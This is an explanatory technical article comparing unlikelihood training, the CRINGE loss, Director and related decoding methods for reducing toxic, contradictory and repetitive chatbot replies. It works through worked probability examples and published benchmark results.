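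Unlikelihood and CRINGE differ mainly in how they treat tokens outside the top k, which a five-token example can't show. Suppose the flagged token and its five best alternatives each have a probability of 0.05, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.70. Unlikelihood directs 0.70/0.95, or 74%, of its total upward push to those thousands, while CRINGE directs none of its push to them. Each of them gets very little from unlikelihood, but some will be nonsense in this position.

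The stronger push also falls on harmless words. In the flagged reply "That is funny", training also sets "That" and "is" against alternatives such as "I" and "sounds". If "That" and "I" each had a probability of 0.05, CRINGE would lower the logit of "That" by 0.50, although nobody objected to that word. Sampling an alternative doesn't solve the assignment problem, and it makes the mistaken push larger for words of middling probability.

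### What if the alternative is no better?

Adolphs and colleagues describe the model as an "approximate oracle" for the missing correct token. They acknowledge that the model must already be good enough to offer reasonable candidates, and that they haven't fully analysed how its quality affects the results. They found improvements with models of 400 million and about 3 billion parameters.

If the alternative in the running example were "hilarious" instead of "sad", the arithmetic would be the same, and one step would raise "hilarious" from 0.30 to 0.50, compared with 0.38 under unlikelihood. If a person had written "That is hilarious" as an example of a good reply, likelihood training would have pushed the logit of "hilarious" up by 0.70. CRINGE pushes it up by 0.57 based only on the model's own ranking. CRINGE therefore helps more than unlikelihood when the alternative is good, but does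 more harm when it is bad.

The same goes for falsehoods. Suppose a user flags "Sydney" as a wrong answer for the capital of Australia, and the model's next choices are "Melbourne" at 0.30 and "Canberra" at 0.10. The program would draw "Melbourne" three times as often as "Canberra". If "Canberra" weren't among the top five, the program would never draw it. When the model gives a wrong answer, its ranking at that point is usually poor, yet the method relies on that ranking to choose the alternative.

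Even when the sampled word is fine, it is only the first word of a departure from the flagged reply. The model samples each word in the context of the flagged reply so far. For "That is funny", three draws might raise the probability of "I" at the start, "sounds" after "That", and "sad" after "That is". What the model writes after that word depends on what it had learned elsewhere, because the negative example contains no complete good reply.

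Xu and colleagues tested the CRINGE loss on a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3x, Meta's update of BlenderBot 3. They had already trained the model on good and bad replies, and they added unsafe replies as negative examples for the loss. Safety in the most hostile conversations rose only from 59.8% to 64.8%, while the share of replies that their reward model judged good fell from 90.4% to 71.3%, and F1 fell from 17.5 to 12.3. The model had begun to produce incoherent messages. The researchers said it may have lacked good examples of what to say on sensitive subjects.

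They got much better results by supplying such examples. In unsafe contexts, they used likelihood training on prepared replies that named the sensitive topic and suggested talking about something else. In harmless contexts, they used the same replies as negative examples, so that the bot wouldn't change the subject all the time. Safety in the most hostile conversations reached 99.6%, the reward model's figure returned to 90.4%, and F1 was 17.2. This version also used the CRINGE loss, which seems to discourage replies well when other training has already given the model a decent alternative, but to be a rather poor substitute for that training.

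Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) tested the CRINGE loss independently in *Click* and found almost no benefit. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and had each model write 25 replies to every prompt. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was 0.450 after likelihood training on acceptable replies alone, 0.453 with unlikelihood and 0.437 with CRINGE.

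This result isn't strong evidence. The researchers tried penalty weights between 0.1 and 0.3 for CRINGE, all below the lowest value that Adolphs and colleagues used. A model also fails the researchers' test if it gives a single bad reply in 25. Bad alternatives could also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

Their own method, called Click, doesn't take the alternative on trust. The model writes 20 replies to each prompt and a classifier labels them. Training then sets each bad reply against a whole reply that the classifier accepted, choosing the most probable one among those less probable than the bad reply. This brought the figure down to 0.084. Choosing the least probable acceptable reply instead gave 0.200. Click differs from CRINGE in several respects, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of checking alternatives. But the comparison between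 the two versions of Click supports one part of the CRINGE design, which is to contrast bad text with something the model already finds likely. (A later version of the CRINGE loss uses pairs of replies that people have ranked.)

### Training again on the model's own replies

The "iterative" in the name refers to a loop around the loss. Adolphs and colleagues first train a classifier on the original positive and negative examples. They then

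1. train the chatbot on the examples with the likelihood and CRINGE losses,
2. have it write new replies to the contexts in the original training data,
3. use the classifier to label each new reply good or bad,
4. add these replies to the examples and train the chatbot again.

People could do the labelling in the third step, but a classifier is much cheaper. It has the same role as a reward model in reinforcement learning, except that it labels between rounds of training and the loss stays the same. The researchers stopped after two iterations, counting the first training as one.

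The second round can repair some of the damage from bad alternatives. If the first round teaches the bot to say "That is hilarious", the bot will probably say so when it writes new replies. A competent classifier will label that reply bad, and "hilarious" will become a flagged token. The loop can also catch a contradiction that the bot rephrases, which training on a fixed list of bad sentences would miss. It helps less when the bot never writes the right answer. In the example of the Australian capital, rejecting "Sydney" and then "Melbourne" might just lead to "Brisbane".

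On the test set for toxic prompts, classifier accuracy rose from 94.5% after one iteration to 99.9% after two. Accuracy also rose in the test with an unrelated toxicity detector, from 97.5% to 99.9%. The gain for contradictions was smaller, from 95.3% to 96.5%.

In general conversation, the average F1 stayed at 17.8 after the second iteration. On topics that hadn't come up in training, F1 fell from 18.4 to 17.8, and the researchers suspected overfitting. That would make sense, because the loop adds new replies to the old contexts but no new contexts.

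Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, used new contexts for the second round. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, treating the preferred answer to each of 10,000 instructions as good and the other answer as bad. For the second iteration, the model answered 20,000 further instructions and a reward model scored the answers. Another language model compared the trained model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Before any training on good and bad answers, the model won 36.7% of the comparisons. It won 45.9% after one iteration and 47.7% after two, averaged over three runs, so most of the improvement came in the first iteration.

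### What the loop inherits from its classifier

If the classifier in the loop labels an acceptable reply bad, the CRINGE loss lowers the probability of its words, and likelihood training makes a bad reply more probable if the classifier accepts it. The reward model that Xu and colleagues used for BlenderBot 3x matched the human label on 87.5% of replies that all three judges had labeled the same way. It was wrong on one in eight of these clear cases, and presumably more often on replies the judges disagreed on.

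Random labeling errors may partly cancel out over many examples, but systematic ones don't. Zheng and colleagues warn that classifiers may overestimate toxicity when a text mentions a minority group, and that methods that train on their labels can inherit the bias. In the CRINGE loop, harmless replies that mention the group would become negative examples, and each further round would add more of them as long as the bot kept mentioning the group.

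The classifier also detects only the kinds of problems its training data covered. A toxicity classifier, for example, doesn't check whether a reply is relevant. In one example from Adolphs and colleagues, the bot responds to an obscene remark by saying it is sorry the user feels that way, then asks, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat." This reply is safe, but a user of BlenderBot 3 might well have flagged it as off topic.

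Each round also changes the text the classifier has to judge. Its training examples came from people and earlier models, while the new replies come from a model that has just learned to avoid what the classifier recognised as bad, so the remaining faults are more likely to be ones it can't detect. When Xu and colleagues examined errors before the second iteration of the full-sized BlenderBot 3x, they found that the reward model was missing some low-quality replies. They added hand-written rules to catch repeated phrases, repeated characters and missing punctuation. They also raised the threshold for using a label, accepting a reply as good or bad only when the predicted probability was above 80%.

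## How does Director keep flagged text out with a second output layer?

Director, which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a second output layer to the model, whereas unlikelihood and CRINGE change the model's next-token logits. The first layer predicts the next token as usual, and the second estimates whether each candidate token would be acceptable. Director multiplies the two results before picking a token, so a developer can strengthen or weaken the second layer's influence without retraining the model.

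### Two probabilities to multiply

Let x be a candidate for the next token, and let "good" mean that the reply is acceptable. The developer wants the probability of x given the text so far and given that the reply is good. Bayes' rule rewrites this as

P(x | text, good) = P(x | text) · P(good | text, x) / P(good | text)

The first factor is the language model's ordinary probability for x. The second is the probability that the reply is acceptable once x is added, which a classifier can estimate. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it only makes the results add up to 1. The probability we want is therefore proportional to the language model's probability times the classifier's.

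The language model can learn from unlabelled text, while the classifier learns from replies labelled good or bad.

### Guiding a model with a separate classifier

Older methods pair an unchanged language model with a separately trained classifier. The simplest is reranking, in which the model generates several complete replies and the program returns the one the classifier scores highest. This adds little time, but it fails when all the replies are bad. Beam search also tends to produce similar candidates, so the classifier may have little to choose from.

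*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) applies the product from Bayes' rule at every token. Its classifier reads the text so far plus a candidate token and predicts whether the finished text will have the desired quality. Yang and Klein trained it on every prefix of each labelled text, using the whole text's label. The method can therefore favour tokens that set up something several words later. In one test, the model had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it wrote "pretty", which left one syllable for "clear".

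A program checked the metre, the rhyme and the sentence ending of 154 such completions. FUDGE passed 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the task and 0% for GPT-2 alone. (Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, partly because the program didn't know his pronunciation.)

The drawback is that scoring each candidate separately takes a lot of computation. Suppose a reply has 20 tokens and the classifier scores ten candidates for each. If it rereads the reply from the start for every candidate, it processes 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2,100 tokens. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) avoids most of this with a classifier that reads only from left to right. It can reuse its results for earlier tokens, so it processes only the new candidates, 200 tokens in all. That is still ten times as many as the language model processes. Yang and Klein reduced the computation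 by using a small classifier and scoring only the 200 tokens with the highest probability under the language model at each position.

In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied chatbots that confused themselves with the person they were talking to in a fantasy role-playing game. A bot playing a guest, for example, met a thief and announced that it had come to steal. Their method, PACER, saves time by rescoring the ten most probable tokens at only a fraction of the positions, then reranks the finished replies.

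| Method | Replies in character | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 88.4% | 1× |
| Reranking finished replies only | 93.0% | 1.1× |
| PACER, 5% of positions | 93.3% | 1.2× |
| PACER, 33% of positions | 94.6% | 3.8× |
| PACER, all positions | 96.3% | 11.5× |

The percentages come from the same classifier that guided the replies, so they are probably too favourable. Human judges found a mistaken identity in 6.5% of the original model's replies, 5.6% after reranking and 4.3% with PACER, but no fault of any kind in 76.0%, 80.3% and 73.9% respectively. PACER seems to have reduced the error its classifier detects without making the replies better overall, though with 100 conversations per model, some of these differences may be due to chance.

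### Two output layers on one transformer

FUDGE and PACER feed each candidate into the classifier as input, so each one needs its own pass through the network. Director avoids these separate passes because its classifier has an output for each candidate.

A transformer, the type of neural network used here, turns the text so far into a list of numbers h. In the models for the safety and contradiction tests, h has 1,024 entries. The ordinary output layer holds a list wᵢ of the same length for every token in the vocabulary, and computes the logit sᵢ = wᵢ · h by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Director's second layer has its own list vᵢ for every token:

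uᵢ = vᵢ · h

cᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−uᵢ))

The second formula is the sigmoid function, which turns the raw score uᵢ into a classifier score between 0 and 1. This score is the estimated probability that the reply is acceptable if token i comes next.

Unlike softmax probabilities, sigmoid scores don't have to add up to 1, so "sad", "hard" and "awful" can all score 0.9 at the same position. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) uses a similar layer for this reason, but only to estimate the quality of text, not to steer it. For a small English–German translation model, the sigmoid scores had a correlation of 0.59 with another program's quality ratings, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary probabilities.

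The language model already has to run the transformer, which does most of the computation. Director reuses the transformer's output, so scoring the whole vocabulary adds about as much work as computing the logits a second time.

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, point out that the earlier methods GeDi and DExperts also scored all candidates in one pass, but used additional language models to do it. Troshin and colleagues also show that one-pass scoring is less flexible, because every score must come from the same short list h. Such a layer may be unable to represent rules that depend heavily on context, such as a long list of forbidden combinations of first names and surnames.

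This limit hardly mattered in tests on toxicity and sentiment, where a one-pass classifier trained to copy a slower one did about as well. Those tests don't show whether the limit matters for contradictions, which depend more on context than toxicity does.

### Training both layers

The classifier loss for a token with score c is −log c if people accepted the reply and −log(1 − c) if they flagged it. The second expression is the unlikelihood loss with c in place of the language model's probability p. But lowering the score of "funny" doesn't directly raise any other token's score, because each score comes from a separate sigmoid.

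The total loss is

L = L(language model) + γ(train) · L(classifier)

Arora and colleagues alternated between batches of unlabelled text for the first loss and batches of labelled replies for the second. Both losses update the shared transformer. Most of their safety data were single remarks without a conversation, so they used each remark as both the context and the reply. This worked better on their validation data than leaving the context empty.

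When a label covers a whole reply, training copies it to every token, so if "That is funny" is flagged, "That" counts as bad too. Suppose 1,000 labelled replies begin with "That" and people flagged 100 of them. The loss is then lowest when "That" scores 0.9, the share of acceptable replies. If other common openings have similar scores, the classifier barely affects the choice between them. Acceptable replies with the same harmless words therefore ease the assignment problem, but only if the labelled data contains enough of them.

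### Choosing the next token

During generation, the probability of a candidate x is

P(x) = P(x | text) · c(x)^γ / Z

where Z is the sum that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent γ is the classifier weight. It is a separate setting from the γ in the training loss, although Arora and colleagues use the same letter for both.

Here is the running example with invented classifier scores:

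| Next token | Language model | Classifier score | Result at γ = 1 | Result at γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.00002 |
| sad | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| hard | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| awful | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| one remaining token | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

At γ = 1, the product for "funny" is 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04. Dividing by the sum of the five products, 0.525, gives "funny" a new probability of about 0.08. The sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so these scores imply that a reply beginning "That is" has a 52.5% chance of being acceptable.

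At γ = 5, the probability of "funny" is close to zero. Raising the classifier's score c to the power γ is the same as adding γ log c to the token's logit, which lowers "funny" by 11.5 and "sad" by only 0.5. "Hard" and "awful" also become less likely relative to "sad" than they were at γ = 1, even though the classifier rates both as acceptable, because the exponent magnifies the differences between 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

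Only γ = 1 follows Bayes' rule. Setting γ to 5 counts one classifier's judgement as if five independent classifiers had all reached it. Yang and Klein noted that they could easily strengthen the classifier in FUDGE, but chose not to because the result would no longer be the conditional probability they wanted.

A high γ can also make the classifier override the language model. Suppose one token has a language-model probability of 0.50 and a classifier score of 0.6, while another has 0.05 and 0.99. At γ = 1, the first is about six times as likely as the second. At γ = 5, the second is slightly more likely, because a classifier score 1.65 times as high is then enough to outweigh a tenfold lead in language-model probability. The model may therefore choose words that are safe but fit the conversation poorly.

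Arora and colleagues nevertheless set γ to 5 in generation and 0.2 in training for their safety model. (Another passage in their paper gives the training value as 0.1.) To reduce contradictions, they used 1 in generation and 0.5 in training, and to reduce repetition, they used 0.8 in generation and 0.1 in training. In the safety tests, raising γ during generation made replies safer but steadily lowered their F1.

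The rule only compares candidates with each other. If all five tokens scored 0.1, that factor would cancel out and "funny" would return to 0.40. Director therefore cannot reject every continuation at once, so the classifier has to steer away from a bad reply before all the candidates score low.

### One label per position

A labelled reply contains only one token at each position, so only one of the many sigmoid scores gets a label there. After "That is", the flagged reply labels "funny" but not "sad" or "hard". Director has to infer the scores for those two words from other replies that contain them.

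Troshin and colleagues describe such data as a table with a row for every text so far, a column for every token and most cells empty. If each row has only one label, a very simple rule can fit them all, such as giving every candidate in a row the same score based only on the text so far. That rule would be useless for choosing a word, because the common factor cancels out. Real data is less extreme, since short beginnings recur with different continuations, but the labels still provide little information about how candidates in the same position compare.

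Arora and colleagues addressed the gap with label normalisation, which adds a separately weighted term to the loss, the average of (cⱼ − 0.5)² over all the unlabelled tokens. This pulls the scores of those tokens towards 0.5. After "That is", training would then push the score for "funny" towards 0 and the scores for all other tokens towards 0.5, so "funny" has to score differently from the rest.

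Label normalisation's pull towards 0.5 also reduces arbitrary differences between tokens that rarely occur in the labelled data. These differences matter at a high γ. With γ = 5, a token that happens to score 0.99 gains a factor of about 30 over one that scores 0.5. But label normalisation doesn't distinguish between good and bad alternatives, so it pulls "sad" towards 0.5 as well.

Dinh and Niehues dealt with missing labels differently. For each correct token, they sampled ten others as negative examples, but skipped any with an especially high probability under the language model, since these might be valid alternatives. This suits their training text, which people wrote as correct answers, but in a chatbot that tends to be toxic, the most probable alternatives may be the ones to avoid.

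### What the shared layers contribute

Arora and colleagues also tested a frozen version, in which they trained only the second output layer and left the transformer and the first output layer unchanged. The table gives the classifier accuracy for safety and for consistency:

| Model | Safe replies | Consistent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 60.7% | 77.0% |
| Director, frozen language model | 77.5% | 91.4% |
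| Director, standard | 90.3% | 92.1% |
| Director, with label normalisation | 93.3% | 94.2% |

Freezing lost more than 40% of the gain in safety, probably because the numbers in h had been trained to predict the next word and a single layer couldn't extract enough information about toxicity from them. The loss was much smaller in the contradiction test, only 0.7 points, so the paper's conclusion that freezing doesn't work well seems too harsh there.

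Label normalisation helped in both tests but did not clearly help against repetition. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, giving the classifier extra layers of its own made it more accurate but used more memory and slowed generation.

### Speed

The speed test used BlenderBot with 400 million parameters. Reranking, FUDGE and PACER each also needed a separate 300-million-parameter classifier in memory.

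| Method | Seconds per reply, safety test | Seconds per reply, contradiction test |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.228 | 0.195 |
| Reranking | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| FUDGE | 1.988 | 7.347 |
| PACER | 3.726 | 7.561 |
| Director | 0.316 | 0.190 |

Director was much faster than FUDGE and PACER, which took between 9 and 39 times as long as the language model alone. Director was 39% slower than the language model in the safety test and slightly faster in the contradiction test. Small differences in these figures mean little, because the frozen version of Director does the same computation per token as the standard one but took a different time in the safety test, 0.523 seconds. Reply length or the load on the computer may explain the difference.

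The speed comparison with PACER also needs some caution, because Arora and colleagues' reported times suggest that they rescored tokens at most or all positions. Shuster and colleagues designed PACER to save time, and rescoring at 5% of positions made their model only 1.2 times slower. At that setting, PACER might have come close to Director in speed, though perhaps with weaker guidance.

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, still lists the need to query a classifier for every candidate as a limitation of guiding each token. Like Director, the reward model in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores every possible next token at once, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how many candidates the program considers. This reward model is separate from the language model, so it takes more computation than Director's second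 layer but leaves the language model unchanged.

### Using one set of logits for both jobs

Adolphs and colleagues tried a smaller version of Director that has no second list of numbers for each token. It computes the classifier score from the language model's own logit:

cᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·sᵢ + b)))

The model has to learn only two additional numbers, a and b, for the whole vocabulary, which saves memory. But this also changes how the method works, because a token with a higher logit always gets a higher classifier score as long as a is positive. In the running example, "funny" has the highest logit, so it would also count as the most acceptable word until training lowered that logit.

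Multiplying by the classifier score therefore can't change the order of the candidates, whatever the value of γ. It only makes the distribution more or less concentrated. The shared variant has to avoid flagged words by changing the language model's logits during training, which makes it closer to unlikelihood training than to the original Director.

The shared variant still worked fairly well. In a rerun of the safety and contradiction tests, it scored 94.4% and 92.5%, compared with 95.2% and 94.7% for Director with two separate layers. Much of the benefit in these tests may therefore come from training on the labelled replies rather than from using a second layer's scores during generation.

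### What a developer can change after training

With unlikelihood and CRINGE, the penalty weight α acts only during training, so a developer who finds the model too cautious has to train it again with a different α. Director's γ can be changed after training. A developer could test several values on the same model, or use a higher one when a user is being abusive and a lower one otherwise.

Anyone with access to the weights could misuse the same flexibility by replacing c with 1 − c in the decoding formula, which would favour the tokens that the classifier scores as bad.

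A separate score is also easier to inspect. When Arora and colleagues ran their classifier on a toxic reply from the original model, the offensive words scored in the bottom tenth of the vocabulary. A developer could use such scores to see which words the classifier rates as undesirable, but not why.

In return, Director needs a modified architecture and special software for generating text, which Adolphs and colleagues count as a drawback.

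Setting γ to 0 removes the second layer's influence, since any positive score raised to the power 0 is 1. Arora and colleagues describe this as a return to standard language modelling, but it doesn't restore the original model, because the first output layer still gets its input from a transformer that the classifier loss has changed. In some of their experiments, the perplexity of Director's language-model layer was slightly higher than that of the original model, presumably because the shared layers had to serve both purposes. Only the frozen version guarantees the original probabilities at γ = 0. With the standard version, a developer who wants them back has to keep a copy of the old weights.

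## Which method best prevents toxic, contradictory and repetitive replies?

No method won every published comparison. CRINGE with a second round of training has the best scores for avoiding toxic replies and contradictions, but the classifier that measured its safety had also labelled some of its training data. Sequence-level unlikelihood did slightly better than Director at avoiding repetition. In the one safety test by outside researchers, Director beat the other two methods by a wide margin.

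All of these comparisons used curated labels, which came from existing datasets or from a program and not from people chatting with the bot.

### How the safety test works

Arora and colleagues designed the test for Director, and Adolphs and colleagues reused it for CRINGE. The starting model is the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, trained on Reddit conversations. The labelled examples come mainly from Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a collection of remarks from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and from two datasets in which people tried to trick a safety classifier or a chatbot.

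After training, each model replies to toxic comments it hasn't seen before, and its score is the share of replies that a safety classifier labels safe. In one comment, an editor swears at someone and tells them to stop sending harassing messages. The original model swore back. Director wrote "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings" and added that it had only been trying to help.

A model could get a perfect score by answering every message with an apology, so the researchers also measured F1 on ConvAI2, a dataset of ordinary conversations from a 2018 competition.

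### How the contradiction test works

The contradiction test uses DECODE, a dataset of conversations in which people labelled whether replies contradict what the speaker said earlier. The models train on both kinds of reply and on ordinary conversations. They then continue conversations from DECODE, and a classifier trained on the same dataset counts the replies without a contradiction.

In one conversation, a speaker said they usually had oatmeal for breakfast and loved a good omelette. The other person asked when they had last made one. The original model, answering for the first speaker, said it had no time for breakfast, contradicting the earlier statement. Director answered "Yes, it was delicious!", which avoids the contradiction but doesn't answer the question.

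### A model with only sigmoids

Adolphs and colleagues added one more method to their comparison, based on an idea Stahlberg and Kumar developed for machine translation. It replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each token. Training pushes the correct token's score towards 1 and a flagged token's score towards 0.

The loss for a flagged token has the same form as in Director's second layer, so it lowers that token's logit without raising any other. A separately weighted term also pushes every unlabelled token towards 0. If "funny" follows "That is" in a flagged reply, training lowers "sad" as well as "funny", and only positive examples can raise "sad".

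The sigmoid-only model is a useful comparison for CRINGE because it shows how well a model can perform when the penalty doesn't promote an alternative.

### The scores

The table gives the test results from Adolphs and colleagues, who took the figures for FUDGE, PACER and reranking from the Director paper. All numbers, including F1, are percentages.

| Model | Safe replies | F1 | Consistent replies | F1 |
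|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4 | 15.9 | 79.3 | 18.0 |
| FUDGE | 62.8 | 15.4 | 88.0 | 16.3 |
| PACER | 73.1 | 15.5 | 91.5 | 17.7 |
| Reranking | 74.6 | 15.3 | 87.0 | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7 | 16.5 | 92.3 | 18.0 |
| Sigmoid-only | 94.7 | 16.5 | 93.8 | 18.9 |
| Director | 95.2 | 16.4 | 94.7 | 17.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5 | 16.5 | 95.3 | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9 | 16.6 | 96.5 | 18.4 |

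In the safety test, all the methods that trained the language model itself on labelled replies beat the methods that left it unchanged and guided it with a separate classifier. Unlikelihood was the weakest of the methods that trained the model, with 13.3% unsafe replies, compared with about 5% for Director, one round of CRINGE and the sigmoid-only model.

Unlikelihood may have done worse because the negative examples were mostly text by other people, and BlenderBot may already have given many of the offensive words a low probability. CRINGE can push the probability of such words down much harder than unlikelihood can. A larger penalty weight could compensate, and the researchers tried weights up to 5, but that also increases the push on harmless words to which the model gives a high probability.

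The differences among Director, the sigmoid-only model and one round of CRINGE are too small to rank them. Director's safety score was 95.2% here, but 90.3% or 93.3%, depending on the version, when Arora and colleagues trained it. Because Director's scores differed by two to five points between research teams, a gap of 0.7 points between two methods means very little. Adolphs and colleagues also describe one round of CRINGE as on par with Director and the sigmoid-only model on the safety validation data.

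The sigmoid-only model's results also suggest that sampling an alternative isn't essential. Its safety score was slightly higher than one-round CRINGE's. It was 1.5 points behind on contradictions, but it had the highest F1 in the table.

### Two rounds against one

The two-round CRINGE model stands out in the safety test, but unlike the other models, it had the advantage of an extra round of training on its own labelled replies.

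That procedure doesn't depend on the CRINGE loss. A developer could label Director's replies in the same way and use them to train its second output layer again, or add them as negative examples for unlikelihood. Adolphs and colleagues didn't test either option, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of another round. A second round also helped Click, Zheng and colleagues' method that contrasts whole replies, by reducing the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 from 0.084 to 0.056.

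The safety comparison also lacks a model trained only on the acceptable examples. The unlikelihood and CRINGE models learned from these examples through ordinary likelihood training, but the original model never saw them, so some of the improvement over 59.4% may have come from the acceptable examples rather than the penalty.

### The classifier that also set the labels

Because the same classifier labelled the replies for CRINGE's second round and scored the finished model, CRINGE could learn from the scorer's errors.

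Suppose 5% of a model's replies are toxic and a classifier misses one in ten of those. The classifier catches toxic replies making up 4.5% of the total, so the model scores 95.5%. If another round of training removes everything the classifier catches, the score rises to 100%, even though 0.5% of the replies are still toxic and the classifier can't detect them.

Arora and colleagues trained Director's second output layer on the same safety data as the classifier that scored the replies, so both would have learned any systematic mistakes in those labels. The other models were less closely connected to that classifier.

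Reranking was more closely linked to the scoring, because Arora and colleagues used the scoring classifier to choose among the candidate replies. Even so, only 74.6% of the chosen replies counted as safe. For the other quarter of the prompts, the classifier must have rated every candidate unsafe, since reranking would otherwise have picked a safe one. Using the scorer to choose replies therefore doesn't guarantee a high score if the model rarely writes safe ones.

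Adolphs and colleagues checked their results with the Perspective API, an online toxicity detector that had played no part in the training:

| Model | Safe on validation prompts (%) | Safe on test prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Unlikelihood | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Sigmoid-only | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| Director | 97.7 | 100.0 |
| CRINGE, one round | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.6 | 99.9 |

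The second round of CRINGE clearly did more than exploit one classifier's mistakes, because it also removed nearly all the replies that the unrelated detector flagged as toxic. But CRINGE's lead over Director disappears on the test prompts. Director's perfect score there is a little odd, since it is 2.3 points above its validation score and no other model's score changed by more than 1.5 points. CRINGE has the better validation score, so it is slightly ahead on the two measures together, but by much less than the 4.7 points in the main comparison.

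The Perspective API also flags fewer replies than the safety classifier, at least for the original model, which leaves little room to distinguish the better methods. There was no second detector for contradictions.

### What people thought of the replies

Arora and colleagues also asked people to judge how Director and the original model replied to 150 toxic comments from the test set. The judges considered 107 of Director's replies safe, compared with 54 of the original model's. They preferred Director's reply 67 times and the original model's 17 times, and saw no difference in the other 66 cases.

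Human ratings confirm that Director made the model safer. People rated 71% of Director's replies as safe, compared with 36% of the original model's. This improvement of 35 percentage points is slightly larger than the one the classifier found, but the classifier rated far more replies as safe: 90% or more for Director and 61% for the original model. With 150 replies, chance could explain a difference of about seven or eight points between the human and classifier ratings, but not differences this large.

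The judges may have applied a stricter standard, for example by objecting to a polite reply that agreed with an insult. A classifier score of 95% or 99.9% doesn't measure the share of replies that people would find acceptable. Adolphs and colleagues ran no human evaluation of this kind, so we don't know how people would have ranked CRINGE, Director and unlikelihood.

### Repetition

For the repetition test, Arora and colleagues first trained the medium-sized version of GPT-2 to continue a web text with its next sentence. The model then wrote continuations, always choosing the most probable token, and a program labeled every token that belonged to a repeated sequence. Director's second output layer learned from these labels. Since they apply to single tokens, the assignment problem doesn't arise.

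The table shows the average number of 3-grams per continuation that had already appeared in the continuation or in the text before it. The combined score covers sequences of one to five tokens and gives longer ones more weight.

| Method | Repeated 3-grams | Combined score | F1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 14.96 | 74.75 | 11.7 | 50.8 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 4.06 | 32.08 | 11.4 | 37.2 |
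| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 1.09 | 16.30 | 11.9 | 29.7 |
| Director, best version | 1.48 | 20.50 | 11.5 | 30.3 |
| Likelihood with beam blocking | 0.19 | 20.99 | 11.5 | 44.2 |

Sequence-level unlikelihood did slightly better than Director on both measures of repetition and on F1. This result is more credible because it is the only one here in which researchers reported that an older method beat their own. Director's advantage is that its training examples can be generated once, before training, whereas sequence-level unlikelihood has to keep generating text during training.

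Some of the improvement comes from shorter continuations, which have less room for repeats. But repeated 3-grams per 100 tokens also fell, from about 29 to 3.7 with sequence-level unlikelihood and to 4.9 with Director. Arora and colleagues also tested the large version of GPT-2 with every continuation fixed at 60 tokens. Director reduced repeated 3-grams from 12.1 to 1.4, with no change in F1.

Beam blocking, applied here to 3-grams, produces by far the fewest repeated 3-grams, but its combined score is no better than Director's. A model with repeated 3-grams blocked can still repeat itself in slightly different words. In one example, the model wrote that a Star Wars panel would be held at the San Diego Convention Center, and then that the "Star Wars Celebration panel" would take place at the same location.

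CRINGE wasn't part of that experiment, but Xu and colleagues later tested it on the same task in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They used whole continuations with repeats as negative examples and continuations generated with beam blocking as positive ones. One round of CRINGE reduced repeated 3-grams from 15.21 to 1.18, compared with 0.89 in human continuations, while F1 fell from 11.65 to 11.25. This puts CRINGE in the same range as sequence-level unlikelihood and Director, but the three can't be ranked because they were trained in separate runs with different labels.

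Unlikelihood is the weakest of the three methods against toxicity but as good as any against repetition, possibly for two reasons. A model stuck in a loop usually assigns a high probability to the next repeated word, and the unlikelihood loss pushes hardest against high-probability words. The sequence-level form also trains on text the model has just written, which the unlikelihood model in the safety test didn't do. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both fit how the loss works.

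### A test by other researchers

In these comparisons, Arora and colleagues tested their own method, Director, and Adolphs and colleagues tested theirs, the CRINGE loss. The teams also overlap, since Jason Weston co-wrote the papers that introduced all three methods. This overlap makes it less likely that anyone deliberately neglected a competing method, but it also means that much of the evidence comes from one group with shared data, code and classifiers.

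The test by Zheng and colleagues at Tsinghua University, in which unlikelihood and CRINGE barely helped a small BlenderBot, also included Director, which did far better:

| Model | Chance of a toxic reply in 25 attempts | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on acceptable replies only | 0.450 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.453 | 0.42 |
| CRINGE | 0.437 | 0.42 |
| Director | 0.164 | 0.26 |
| Click | 0.084 | 0.49 |

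The last column measures variety as the number of different two-word sequences in the 25 replies, relative to their length. Director's replies were much more alike than those of the other models, which probably helped its toxicity score. Suppose 2.4% of a model's replies are toxic. The chance that at least one of its 25 replies to a prompt is toxic is about 45% if the replies are independent, but only 2.4% if they are all the same. But low variety can't fully explain low toxicity, because Click had the lowest toxicity and the highest variety.

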